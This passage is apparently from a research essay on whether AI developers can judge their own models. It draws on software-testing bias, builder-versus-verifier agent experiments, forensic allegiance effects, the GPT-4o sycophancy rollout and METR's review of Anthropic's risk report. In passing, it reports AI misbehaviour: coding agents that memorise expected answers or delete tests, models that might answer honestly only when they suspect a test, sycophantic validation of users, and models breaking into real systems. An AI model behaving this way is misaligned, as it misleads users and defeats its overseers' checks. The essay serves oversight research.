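All of these studies used systems far simpler than today's language models, and none of the systems was trying to deceive anyone, so the effects may be quite different in size for someone auditing a modern model. The apartment study also revealed the model's entire calculation, whereas a sparse autoencoder gives only a partial and sometimes misleading picture. The internals in that study gave participants little reason to doubt the price beyond what the apartment's description already gave them, but a judge comparing two identical denials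 can only guess without using the internals. People's limited attention and respect for numbers probably do carry over, because these are traits of the judge. It would be easy to test whether auditors benefit from a warning about an unusual case, or from forming an opinion before looking at the tool.

### Auditors with modern tools

Studies of people using the newer tools have mostly collected opinions. Kerrigan and colleagues gave five doctoral students, all familiar with sparse autoencoders, half an hour to explore the news model. The students liked the software but wanted to see whole articles rather than fragments. When a feature appeared in many of the model's errors, they could not tell from a fragment whether the model was wrong or the article was mislabeled. One said the autoencoder's quality would limit the software's usefulness. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component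 Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reports another user study, which also relied on subjective ratings after short sessions. Neither study measured whether people detected deception more accurately with the tools, so the sandbagging game remains the closest test of human auditors.

Even if probes become very accurate, a person who makes the final decision may lose some of that accuracy. In an experiment on lies told by people, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* measured how well participants identified lies after seeing an AI detector's verdicts. The detector alone ranked a lie as more suspect than a true statement 90% of the time. Participants who saw its verdicts did so 76% of the time, a fall in d′ from about 1.8 to 1.0.

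An auditor cannot safely adopt that rule without knowing how accurate the probe is on the model being audited. AISI found that a probe that works on models instructed to lie can perform much worse on models trained to lie. To decide how much to trust the probe's score, the auditor would need labelled lies and honest statements from the same model or a very similar one.

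## Why builders miss faults in their own work

A programmer who has just written a program can read every line and usually remembers why it is there, which is more access than any auditor has to a language model. Yet software engineers have long advised against relying on programmers' tests of their own work. Faults in ordinary programs are much easier to plant and count than deceptions, so research on software testing shows more clearly what builders overlook.

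### One function and two sets of tests

Suppose a shop gives a programmer this specification: "Delivery is free if the customer spends at least $50. Otherwise it costs $5." The shop means the amount the customer pays after any discount. The programmer takes it to mean the listed price, and writes this function:

```
def delivery_fee(price, discount):
    if price >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
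```

The programmer then tests the function, and so does an outsider who has read only the specification and understood it as the shop did.

| Tester | Price | Discount | Fee the tester expects | Fee the program gives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | $80 | $0 | $0 | $0 | Pass |
| Programmer | $20 | $0 | $5 | $5 | Pass |
| Programmer | $60 | $20 | $0 | $0 | Pass |
| Outsider | $50 | $0 | $0 | $0 | Pass |
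| Outsider | $60 | $20 | $5 | $0 | Fail |
| Outsider | $30 | $40 | Unclear | $5 | Question for the shop |

The programmer's first two tests would pass under either reading, so they don't show which one is right. The third could have exposed the mistake, but the programmer worked out the expected fee from the same misreading that produced the code, so the test passes even though the program is wrong.

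A programmer may write a function from an idea of how it should behave, then use the same idea to choose the tests and decide the right answers. Passing these tests shows only that the code matches the idea. More tests of this kind will make the programmer more confident without showing whether the idea matches the specification.

The outsider's last test exposes a gap in the specification, which doesn't cover discounts larger than the price. The programmer's code already gives an answer in that case, so the programmer may never notice that there was a decision to make. The outsider could misread the specification too, but the mistake would go undetected only if both misread it in the same way.

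### Myers's rule

The advice against testing one's own program is best known from Glenford Myers's textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, first published in 1979. Lecture slides from the University of Auckland (2015) quote the rule: "A programmer should avoid attempting to test his or her own program." Myers compared programmers to writers, who should know better than to proofread their own work. The lecturer objects that good writers revise a draft several times before showing it to anyone. That is a good reason for authors to check their work first, but it doesn't show that their check is enough.

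Purdue University's notes on *The Art of Software Testing* give two reasons for the rule. Programmers know what the code is supposed to do, so they may not recognise when it does something else, and they don't really want to find errors. The second reason is about motive, so it would apply to anyone who wanted the program released.

Myers also advised testers to write down the expected output before running a test. Otherwise they are likely to accept a plausible wrong answer because of "the eye seeing what it wants to see" (second edition, extracted in O'Reilly's *Software Testing Principles*). Writing it down first helps against careless reading of the output, but not against a misread specification, since the programmer in the example could have written down the wrong fee.

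### Tests that people expect to pass

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear that it fits, but won't learn whether the guess is right. Trying 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess is too narrow, because that triple fits too.

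Wason's participants whose first announced rule was correct had proposed an average of 1.79 triples that contradicted their current hypothesis for every one that fitted it, according to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which adapts the task for language models. For those whose first rule was wrong, the average was 0.24.

Testing cases that fit one's hypothesis isn't always a mistake. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what psychologists called confirmation bias is better understood as a general "positive test strategy". Such tests can refute a hypothesis that is too broad. The programmer's third test was of this kind, since their rule gave free delivery to too many customers. But Wason's participants had an experimenter who knew the rule and answered truthfully, while a programmer testing alone has to choose each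 test and also decide what the correct result would be.

Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, looked for the same habit in software testing. In two experiments, people with different levels of expertise mostly tested the functions that the specification explicitly described and neglected what might happen outside it. Greater expertise and a more complete specification each reduced the habit, but neither removed it.

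In a companion paper, *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (1994), Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification and whether the program contained errors. They found strong bias in every condition. Expertise and fuller specifications again partly reduced it, while errors in the program sometimes made it worse. In a second study, testers talked aloud as they worked, and their comments suggested that they took their ideas for tests from the specification.

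The experimenters decided which programs contained errors, so the testers presumably had not written the programs. An outsider can therefore have the habit too. But an outsider usually doesn't share the builder's other handicap of having already written a misreading into the code.

It is unclear what sort of expertise helps. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 65 articles on 37 biases. Confirmation bias appeared in 23 of the articles, seven of them about testing. The review reports that knowledge of a program's subject affected positive test bias but programming expertise seemed to have no effect. This would fit the 1994 results if the expert testers did better because they knew more about the subject or about testing, not because they were better programmers. It would also fit the studies of AI explanations, in which people discriminated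 better when they relied on what they already knew about a question.

Mohanani and colleagues found no strong evidence that any proposed remedy for these biases works in software engineering. One untested suggestion is to tell developers to look for evidence of problems instead of evidence that the program works.

### Does the bias leave faults behind?

In *Empirical analyses of the factors affecting confirmation bias* (2010), Calikli and Bener gave Wason's number task to 36 employees of a large European telecommunications company and 28 graduate students of computer engineering. Participants also took a written test based on another of Wason's tasks. In the original version of that task, a person sees four cards showing D, K, 3 and 7, and has to say which to turn over to check that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choices are D and 7, because a D behind the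 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 3, although nothing on the back of that card could break the rule.

Experience in software made almost no difference to the results. Among the students, the more experienced scored higher only on software-themed questions (0.83 against 0.72). Among the employees, experience made no significant difference. The students did better than the employees overall, which Calikli and Bener attribute to courses in logical reasoning, though the two groups differed in many other ways.

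The researchers then examined ten releases of the company's customer-service software. They grouped developers who had worked on the same files, and measures from the two tests accounted for about 42% of the variation between groups in the share of defective files. That link is surprisingly strong, and there are good reasons to doubt its size. The 124 groups were drawn from only 17 developers, but the statistical model treated groups with members in common as if they were separate. Some of the measures, such as scores and completion times, probably also reflect general reasoning ability. The result supports a connection between how developers reason and how many defects they leave, but not an estimate of how many defects confirmation bias causes.

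Surprisingly, testers who reported more bugs than average seemed more prone to confirmation bias, and every tester whom the written test classed as a "falsifier" had reported fewer than average. But testers who reported many bugs also let many through to customers (the correlation was 0.82). Calikli and Bener suggest that these testers may have received worse code or reported many trivial bugs. The number of bugs a tester reports is evidently a poor measure of skill, as is the number of alarms an auditor raises.

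Programmers now spend much of their time checking code that an AI wrote, so they less often test their own code, but they still seem prone to bias. For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers work for an hour each on their own or open-source projects. They labelled 48.8% of the developers' 2,013 actions as biased, and 56.4% of the actions that involved a language model. These percentages reflect the researchers' judgments about behaviour and do not measure how many faults the developers missed.

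### What builders know

The Register's *Rules of Thumb (sometimes) considered harmful* (2005) argues that if programmers never tested their own work, independent testers would find the careless errors efficiently but run out of time for the complicated ones. The programmer can fix a careless error in minutes and knows which parts were difficult to write or finished in a hurry. An outsider has to learn the system before making an informed guess about where it is likely to fail.

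Evidence on independent testing by people is mixed. *Methodology evaluation*, a NASA report on a method that used independent verification, found fewer misunderstandings of the requirements, earlier discovery of errors and cheaper final testing. But the method did not reduce design errors or improve software quality. This is roughly what one would expect if a second reader's main advantage is noticing misreadings.

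*A practical experience with independent verification and validation* compared four similar flight-dynamics projects, two with independent verifiers and two earlier ones without. The verifiers did not help the process overall or improve the product. Four projects are too few to rule out a useful effect. The two reports may also describe some of the same work.

In *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996), two groups built a system from the same requirements, and only one had independent verifiers. This is a better comparison, but with one group on each side, any difference could come from the developers' skill. All three studies compared whole projects. A direct comparison of judgment would need a program's developers and outsiders to test the same code for the same number of hours, and none of the studies did this.

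### An AI builder and its verifiers

An experiment with AI agents comes closer to that comparison. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services from written specifications. One handled documents and payments, one handled room bookings, and one handled equipment loans. The builder wrote its own tests, and then other agents, the verifiers, wrote tests for the same programs. Each verifier worked in a fresh context, so it saw none of the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests.

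The researchers measured how good the tests were using 46 seeded faults, each a small change to a correct reference program. They wrote 14 themselves and had models from two other companies write the rest. With five runs per service, each set of tests had 230 chances to catch a fault. A test counted only if the correct program passed it, so a verifier couldn't score well by rejecting everything.

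| Who wrote the tests | What the writer could read | Seeded faults caught | Correct programs blocked | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification and its own work | 85.1% | 0 of 15 | None |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification | 90.6% | 6 of 15 | 67,000 |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification and code | 93.7% | 6 of 15 | 76,000 |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification first, code later | 95.4% | 8 of 15 | 126,000 |
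| GPT-5.5, fresh context | Specification first, code later | 85.1% | 0 of 15 | 70,000 |

Sion and April registered two comparisons in advance. One compared the builder with the Claude verifier that read the specification before the code, and the other compared that verifier with GPT-5.5. The Claude verifier caught 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder did, the builder caught one fault more often than the verifier, and they tied on the other 34 (p = 0.006). They did equally well on the loan service, so the whole difference came from the other two.

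The builder read the specification correctly, and its final programs passed every hidden test in all 15 runs. It therefore produced no natural faults to find, so the experiment shows a benefit only for planted faults. However, the builder never tested some of the details it had implemented correctly. For instance, a payment service uses an idempotency key, a label that stops a repeated request from charging the customer twice. The builder correctly tied each key to the user. When the researchers changed the reference program to tie it to the login session instead, the builder's tests did not detect the change. The verifier succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on this fault and a similar one. Such gaps in the tests would matter if somebody later changed the code and relied on the old tests.

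The verifier had the same weights as the builder, so a difference between models can't explain why it did better. The obvious explanation is its fresh context, but once the verifier could read the code, it also received up to six altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch, and could add tests for them. Neither the builder nor the verifier that saw only the specification got this help, and that verifier still caught 90.6% of faults. This suggests that the fresh context mattered, though the researchers had not registered that comparison in advance.

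Reading the code seems to have helped the verifiers find faults, but it may also have kept them from noticing gaps in the specification. Sion and April had deliberately left five points of the document service's specification open, such as whether an empty idempotency key was valid. Claude raised that question in 3 of 5 runs when it saw only the specification, and in all 5 when it read the specification before the code. When it had the code from the start, it never raised any of the five. Perhaps the code had already settled them, as the programmer's function did for the oversized discount. GPT-5.5 never raised any of them either, though it began without the code, so reading order can't be the whole explanation.

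Verification used between 67,000 and 126,000 tokens (words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes) per run. The verifier that used the most tokens made 24 more catches than the builder over the 15 runs, using roughly 80,000 tokens for each extra catch. It also blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs. Only 0.7% of its tests were actually wrong, but a single wrong test is enough to block a program. If each test independently had a 0.7% chance of being wrong, a set of 100 would contain at least one wrong test about half the time (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰).

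The number of correct programs blocked was even higher at first, because the researchers' software ran some valid tests incorrectly. This error accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they initially counted as invalid. In one run, the builder identified the cause and refused to change its code. It knew the code well enough to see that the complaint was false, whereas a judge without that knowledge might have accepted it. An organisation could have outsiders look for faults and let the builder dispute their findings, provided that someone else decides the disputes.

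### When the judge and the system are the same model

Developers often use one AI model to judge another from the same family. For example, when Anthropic searched its records for more incidents like the Mythos 5 attack, it had Claude review the flagged transcripts. Sion and April point to two risks in this practice. They cite research that found that language models favour their own writing when used as evaluators, a bias known as self-preference. Two copies of a model may also make the same mistakes, because they share training data and tendencies.

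These risks affect a judge in different ways. A judge with self-preference needs more evidence to call a model deceptive if that model is like itself. Lowering the 
threshold for such models could correct for this. But changing the threshold doesn't help if the judge sees no sign of the deception, and adding a second judge helps only if that judge sees one.

Suppose two judges each miss a share m of deceptions, and the correlation between their misses is ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The share that both miss is then

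m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two judges each miss 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both will miss the same case 4% of the time. This rises to 12% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20% if the correlation is 1, in which case the second judge adds nothing.

Choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee a low correlation. Sion and April cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which independently developed programs still tended to fail on the same inputs. In their own results for the loan service, every set of tests that Claude wrote missed the same one of the 15 faults in every run. GPT-5.5 did not catch any fault more often than the best Claude verifier, so it must have missed that one every time too. The two models may share a blind spot, or the fault may just have been hard to find.

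Overall, GPT-5.5 caught fewer faults than the Claude verifier with the same instructions. It did worse on 13 faults, equally well on 33 and better on none. This is some evidence against the idea that a judge from another model family is always better, but it comes from a single pair of models. GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at the task, and it used little more than half as many tokens. The models were also writing tests for code, and self-preference might matter more when a model judges whether a related model is honest.

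Sharing a make-up with the system it judges doesn't give a model any knowledge of that system, just as having a brain doesn't teach a person neurology. Claude can't look up what its developers rewarded unless someone gives it the documents. A shared make-up doesn't guarantee familiarity either, since GPT-5 could recognise its own generation's answers and GPT-4 could not. A model from another company that had read the training records would know more about the system than a sibling model that had not.

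### Bugs do not hide

Unlike the programmer with the delivery function, developers of a language model don't write its weights line by line. They know what they meant to train and how they trained it, but not what the model does in every case. They can still repeat the programmer's mistake. If they overlooked a way that a reward favoured flattery, they may well overlook it again when they choose what to test.

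The delivery function charges the wrong fee on every $60 order with a $20 discount, whether or not it is being tested, so a tester who tries that order will find the bug. A deceptive model, however, might answer honestly whenever it suspects a test, and an auditor who asks the right question may still get a misleading answer. The tester also usually has a specification that settles whether a fee is wrong, while a judge of deception often has nothing comparable to check a model's intentions against.

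Coding agents that cheat on their tests fall somewhere in between. Sion and April cite research in which agents passed the tests they could see and failed hidden ones, in some cases because they had memorised the expected answers. In other research, agents altered or deleted tests. An agent can cheat in these ways without planning to mislead anyone, since its task ends when the tests pass. Sion and April therefore recommend hiding the verifier's tests from the builder and showing it only examples of what went wrong. An outsider's tests also help with a model that might recognise an evaluation, because the model is less likely to have seen them in training. But a sufficiently capable model could recognise unfamiliar tests too, and then independence alone would not be enough to expose it.

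## Familiarity, loyalty and a stake in the result

The programmer in the delivery example passed a faulty program because they misread something. A builder who has misread nothing may still judge a system too kindly. People tend to trust what they have known for a long time and to favour the side they work for, and they may gain from a favourable verdict. Employees of AI companies are usually exposed to all three influences, so the influences are hard to tell apart in the companies' own records. Research on lies between people, on expert witnesses and on factory inspections separates them somewhat better.

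### Knowing the speaker and knowing the situation

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled studies in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from true statements without special training or equipment. The participants were right 54% of the time. They recognised 47% of the lies and wrongly doubted 39% of the true statements. That gives a d′ of about 0.2, which means they could barely tell the two apart, and a c of about +0.18, which means they leaned towards belief.

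Most of those judges were listening to strangers. In *Deception Detection and Relationship Development* (1986), Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks found that being closer did not make dating partners better at detecting each other's lies. The closer the relationship, the more confident people were that they could spot their partner's lies. Confident people were more inclined to presume that their partner was honest, which was associated with lower accuracy. The evidence is correlational, since researchers can't assign couples to be close. People may also get better at lying to someone they know.

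Familiarity with the situation, by contrast, seems to help judges detect lies. Marc-André Reinhard, Siegfried Sporer and colleagues reported in *Listening, Not Watching* (2011) that judges who knew the kind of situation a speaker was describing classified true and false statements more accurately. They also paid more attention to what the speaker said and less to how the speaker behaved. A former waiter, for example, can check a made-up account of a Saturday night shift against their own knowledge of the job, even if they don't know the speaker.

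Both findings can hold because knowing the situation gives a judge more evidence, which raises d′, while knowing the speaker can raise c, the amount of evidence the judge demands before suspecting a lie. The table uses invented figures to show what happens when a judge has one kind of familiarity or both.

| Judge | d′ | c | Lies caught | True statements doubted | Accuracy, if half are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
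| A stranger to both | 1.0 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| Knows the situation | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| Trusts the speaker | 1.0 | 1.0 | 31% | 7% | 62% |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.0 | 40% | 4% | 68% |

The last judge is better than the stranger at telling lies from truth but, being more trusting, catches far fewer lies. Their overall accuracy is almost the same, so measuring only accuracy would suggest that familiarity made no difference. The last judge's trust may be reasonable if the speaker seldom lies and those lies do little harm.

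People who build AI systems often have both kinds of familiarity. An engineer who wrote a coding test knows what an honest report of the result should contain, and may also have worked happily with the model for months. Whether those months make engineers more trusting is an open question, and the little evidence on AI users suggests the opposite. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people with experience of AI were less ready than others to follow its advice, whether it was right or wrong.

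Developers sometimes cite their familiarity with their models as a reason for confidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment (goals or dispositions at odds with what the developer intended) is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its current models, partly because of the company's experience with earlier ones. This argument is only as strong as Anthropic's ability to detect such misalignment in those earlier models, because a model that hid it successfully would have left the same record as a model without it.

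### The same files for opposite sides

Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues ran an unusually direct test of loyalty, published as *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and falsely led some to believe that they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers offered 118 practitioners from several states a two-day workshop on the relevant tests in exchange for paid consulting work.

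Each expert scored the offenders in four cases, all from genuine records, on two widely used risk assessment instruments. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The two groups' averages differed by up to 0.85 standard deviations (d = 0.85). With a gap that large, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

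In real trials, lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, so a difference between the two sides' witnesses doesn't show that working for a side changed anyone's opinion. Here the researchers assigned the experts to sides, so lawyers' choice of experts can't explain the difference. The experts may not have noticed the influence. "Nobody thinks they're the hired gun," Murrie said in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

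The experiment can't show which side was more accurate, because nobody knew the correct scores. The two groups seem to have differed in criterion, each reading ambiguous material in its client's favour, but one side might have been right and the other wrong. The experiment also doesn't completely isolate loyalty. The experts' pay did not depend on their scores, but some may have hoped that a satisfied client would hire them again.

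The effect was much larger on the more subjective of the two instruments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. If the same holds for AI, a judge's employer should matter little in deciding whether a model submitted malicious code, and a good deal more in deciding whether the model believed its target was simulated. Anthropic's July 2026 explanation, which it later withdrew, answered the second kind of question. But that is only one case, and the company blamed haste.

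The clearest evidence for the effect of a direct gain comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors regularly reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under these rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

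The auditors in Gujarat came from outside the factories and knew how to take a reading, but neither kept them honest. Many of them probably knew the true figures, or could have. A stake in the result can change what a judge reports without changing what the judge sees, and knowing more about the system doesn't prevent that.

### A warning about GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

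One of those checks relies on people who know the models very well. Before each release, experienced model designers chat at length with the candidate to get a feel for it, a practice OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that this version felt slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to launch the update rather than hold it back because of the testers' impressions alone.

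The testers deserve some credit for insight, since they noticed something that the automated evaluations had missed. But this was at best one correct detection, and OpenAI does not report the testers' false-alarm rate, which is how often they have the same feeling about updates that turn out to be fine. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had expressed vague doubts about all of them, their doubts about this one would be very weak evidence of a problem.

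They also missed a problem that people at the company had the facts to predict, though apparently nobody put those facts together in time. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI now believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI does not say whether the testers knew about the new signal, which would have given them a reason to test for flattery. The company also had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release process had no test for sycophancy.

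The company then made a poor decision with the evidence it had, by treating users' approval as an answer to the testers' worry. People will probably like a model that has become more helpful, but they will probably also like one that has become more flattering, as Naveed and Fain's participants did. The trial was therefore almost useless for telling a good update from a sycophantic one. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, the programmer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and user trials overrule the testers. OpenAI agrees that launching was the wrong decision and says it will now block a release on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good.

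The testers' warning was less clear than the phrase "failure to act on a warning" suggests, though the phrase describes the last step well. Their unease was real information, but the company found it difficult to use in that form. A colleague who says the tone is odd is much easier to overrule than one who says the model is telling people whatever they want to hear. If the testers had named the problem, somebody could have checked it in an afternoon by giving the model opposite sides of the same dispute.

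The episode is weaker evidence about loyalty or gain. A company benefits from releasing a model that users like, and this may have made the favourable numbers more persuasive, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that it did. OpenAI also wrote the account afterwards, when it was easy to recognise a vague remark about tone as a warning. Some testers, whatever their ties to the company, did voice doubts about a product it wanted to release.

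### Two companies test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models with some of the usual safeguards turned off, and both published their findings in August. A company has a stake in finding faults in a competitor's models and in not finding them in its own. Anthropic nonetheless reported, in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, mainly because they were too willing to help with misuse.

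Anthropic also ran the tests on its own models, with unflattering results. Every model from either company except o3 showed some sycophancy. In the more extreme cases, which were especially common with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a model eventually validated the beliefs of a simulated user who seemed delusional.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them. They did worse in some other tests, and in one on factual accuracy they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. Each company had better access to its own models and knew them far better, which made a fair comparison difficult.

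That warning is about familiarity rather than bias, and familiarity could lead a tester to find more faults or fewer. Someone who has used a model for a year knows how to phrase a task so the model does well, and also where it tends to go wrong. A tester new to the model may miss a fault, or may cause one by setting up the test badly.

Anthropic's praise for o3 went against its commercial interest, which makes it more believable. But each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which may have made both more polite. The exercise can't reveal an allegiance effect like the one Murrie and colleagues measured, because the companies ran different tests. Measuring that effect would have required staff from both companies to score the same transcripts.

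### METR and Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Its reasons include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, and Claude belongs to the family of models being assessed.

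Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of that argument in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

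The builder and the outsider agreed that the risk is low, but their reasons, which a simple tally would leave out, have very different consequences. If the risk is low because training has made the models trustworthy, it may stay low as they improve. If it is low because the models can't do much harm, that reassurance weakens with each more capable model, and a company that credits its training could be slow to notice.

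Jurkovic and colleagues, who were outside reviewers, read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally independent reviewer who read only the public version would probably have judged the monitoring too generously.

Anthropic's staff had seen the same examples, though, so the information alone doesn't account for METR's view. METR's independence may explain the difference, but METR may also have demanded stronger proof or known of failures elsewhere that made these look worse. The two sides may also have been closer than they appear, since Anthropic's report has its own section on the important limitations of its monitoring. We can't separate these explanations because reviewers weren't randomly assigned to work for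 either side. The review does establish that an outsider can use a company's evidence against part of the company's case and get the result published. Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact the review, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

METR has reached similarly mixed verdicts on another part of Anthropic's reports, about the risk that AI takes over research and development. These reviews involve the same two parties, though they don't concern deception. In May 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in the February report but found the evidence for it inadequate. For the August report, METR had extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's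 early warning threshold.

Readers did not share METR's greater access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its accompanying assessment, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions affected important evidence, and it did. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgment for much of the argument, so METR's own interests matter more.

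Outsiders can also help by asking for material. In July 2026, after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts that METR had requested, its staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the omission to the company's reliance on AI agents for the search, given the volume of transcripts and its wish to disclose quickly. A company that would rather not find more incidents might also stop looking early, but Anthropic reported the omission itself and then searched far more widely.

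### What an outsider stands to lose

METR depends on AI companies for access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. None of them had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but any of them could have left the project without the public hearing about it. METR says its need for good relationships with the companies influenced these terms and some smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

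Any careful author leaves out claims that can't be defended. But if METR would have kept a flattering claim that was just as weak, it was holding criticism to a higher standard than praise, which is a mild form of the allegiance effect. METR stands by its conclusions, and outsiders can't check what it left out.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, much as government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small for the job and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. The essay also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues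 that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

These are good reasons to doubt that METR is as independent as a regulator could be, but they don't show that its verdicts are wrong. METR called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate, which an organisation wholly captured by the company would be very unlikely to do. A milder bias could still have softened other passages or kept some criticisms out. The ties may also come partly from expertise, because the people who understand these models best have often trained, worked or lived alongside those who build them. Stricter rules on independence would exclude some judges who are inclined to trust the speaker, but also some of those who know the situation best.

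## Blinding judges and testing the question directly

An organisation that can't find expert judges without ties to a developer can still blind the judges it has by withholding information that could bias their verdicts. In AI evaluation, however, the facts most likely to bias a judge, such as how a developer trained a model, may also help the judge most.

### What "developer-blind" can mean

"Developer-blind evaluation" could mean at least three things. The judges may not know whose model they are rating. They may not know how the developer built it or what result anyone hopes for. Or the developer may not see the test items in advance. The table splits the second meaning in two, because hiding how a model was built has much greater drawbacks than hiding what result people hope for.

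| Information withheld | From whom | Bias it removes | Useful knowledge it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's name | Judge | Loyalty, rivalry and reputation | Experience of the same developer's earlier models |
| The model's construction | Judge | Expectations based on the design | Leads from the training data and rewards |
| The hoped-for result | Judge | The pull towards a welcome verdict | Almost none |
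| The test items | Developer | Training the model to pass, or choosing items it passes | The developer's chance to point out a faulty test |

The forensic experts in Murrie and colleagues' experiment favoured the side that hired them, which they could not have done without knowing which side it was. Judges of an AI system don't need to know that its developer hopes it is honest, because that hope isn't evidence of honesty. But withholding facts about its training could deprive them of useful evidence, since such facts gave three teams in the 2025 auditing game something to search.

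Hiding the test items does not correct a judge's bias. It can also delay the discovery that a test is broken, because a developer may be the first to notice, as the AI builder was in Sion and April's experiment.

### Evidence first, context later

Forensic scientists have the same problem with information that is both relevant and biasing. A fingerprint examiner has to compare a crime-scene print with a suspect's, but one who sees the suspect's print first may start finding its features in a smudge. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) propose a procedure called linear sequential unmasking in *Context Management Toolbox*. The examiner analyses the crime-scene print, documents the analysis and states a level of confidence before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may then revise the analysis within limits. For example, a laboratory might cap the number of changes, or have a second examiner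 review the evidence blind when the first wants to change a confident judgement. A case manager can keep information with no bearing on the comparison, such as a confession, from the examiner.

In an audit, the transcript corresponds to the crime-scene print, the facts about training to the suspect's print, and the developer's hopes to the confession.

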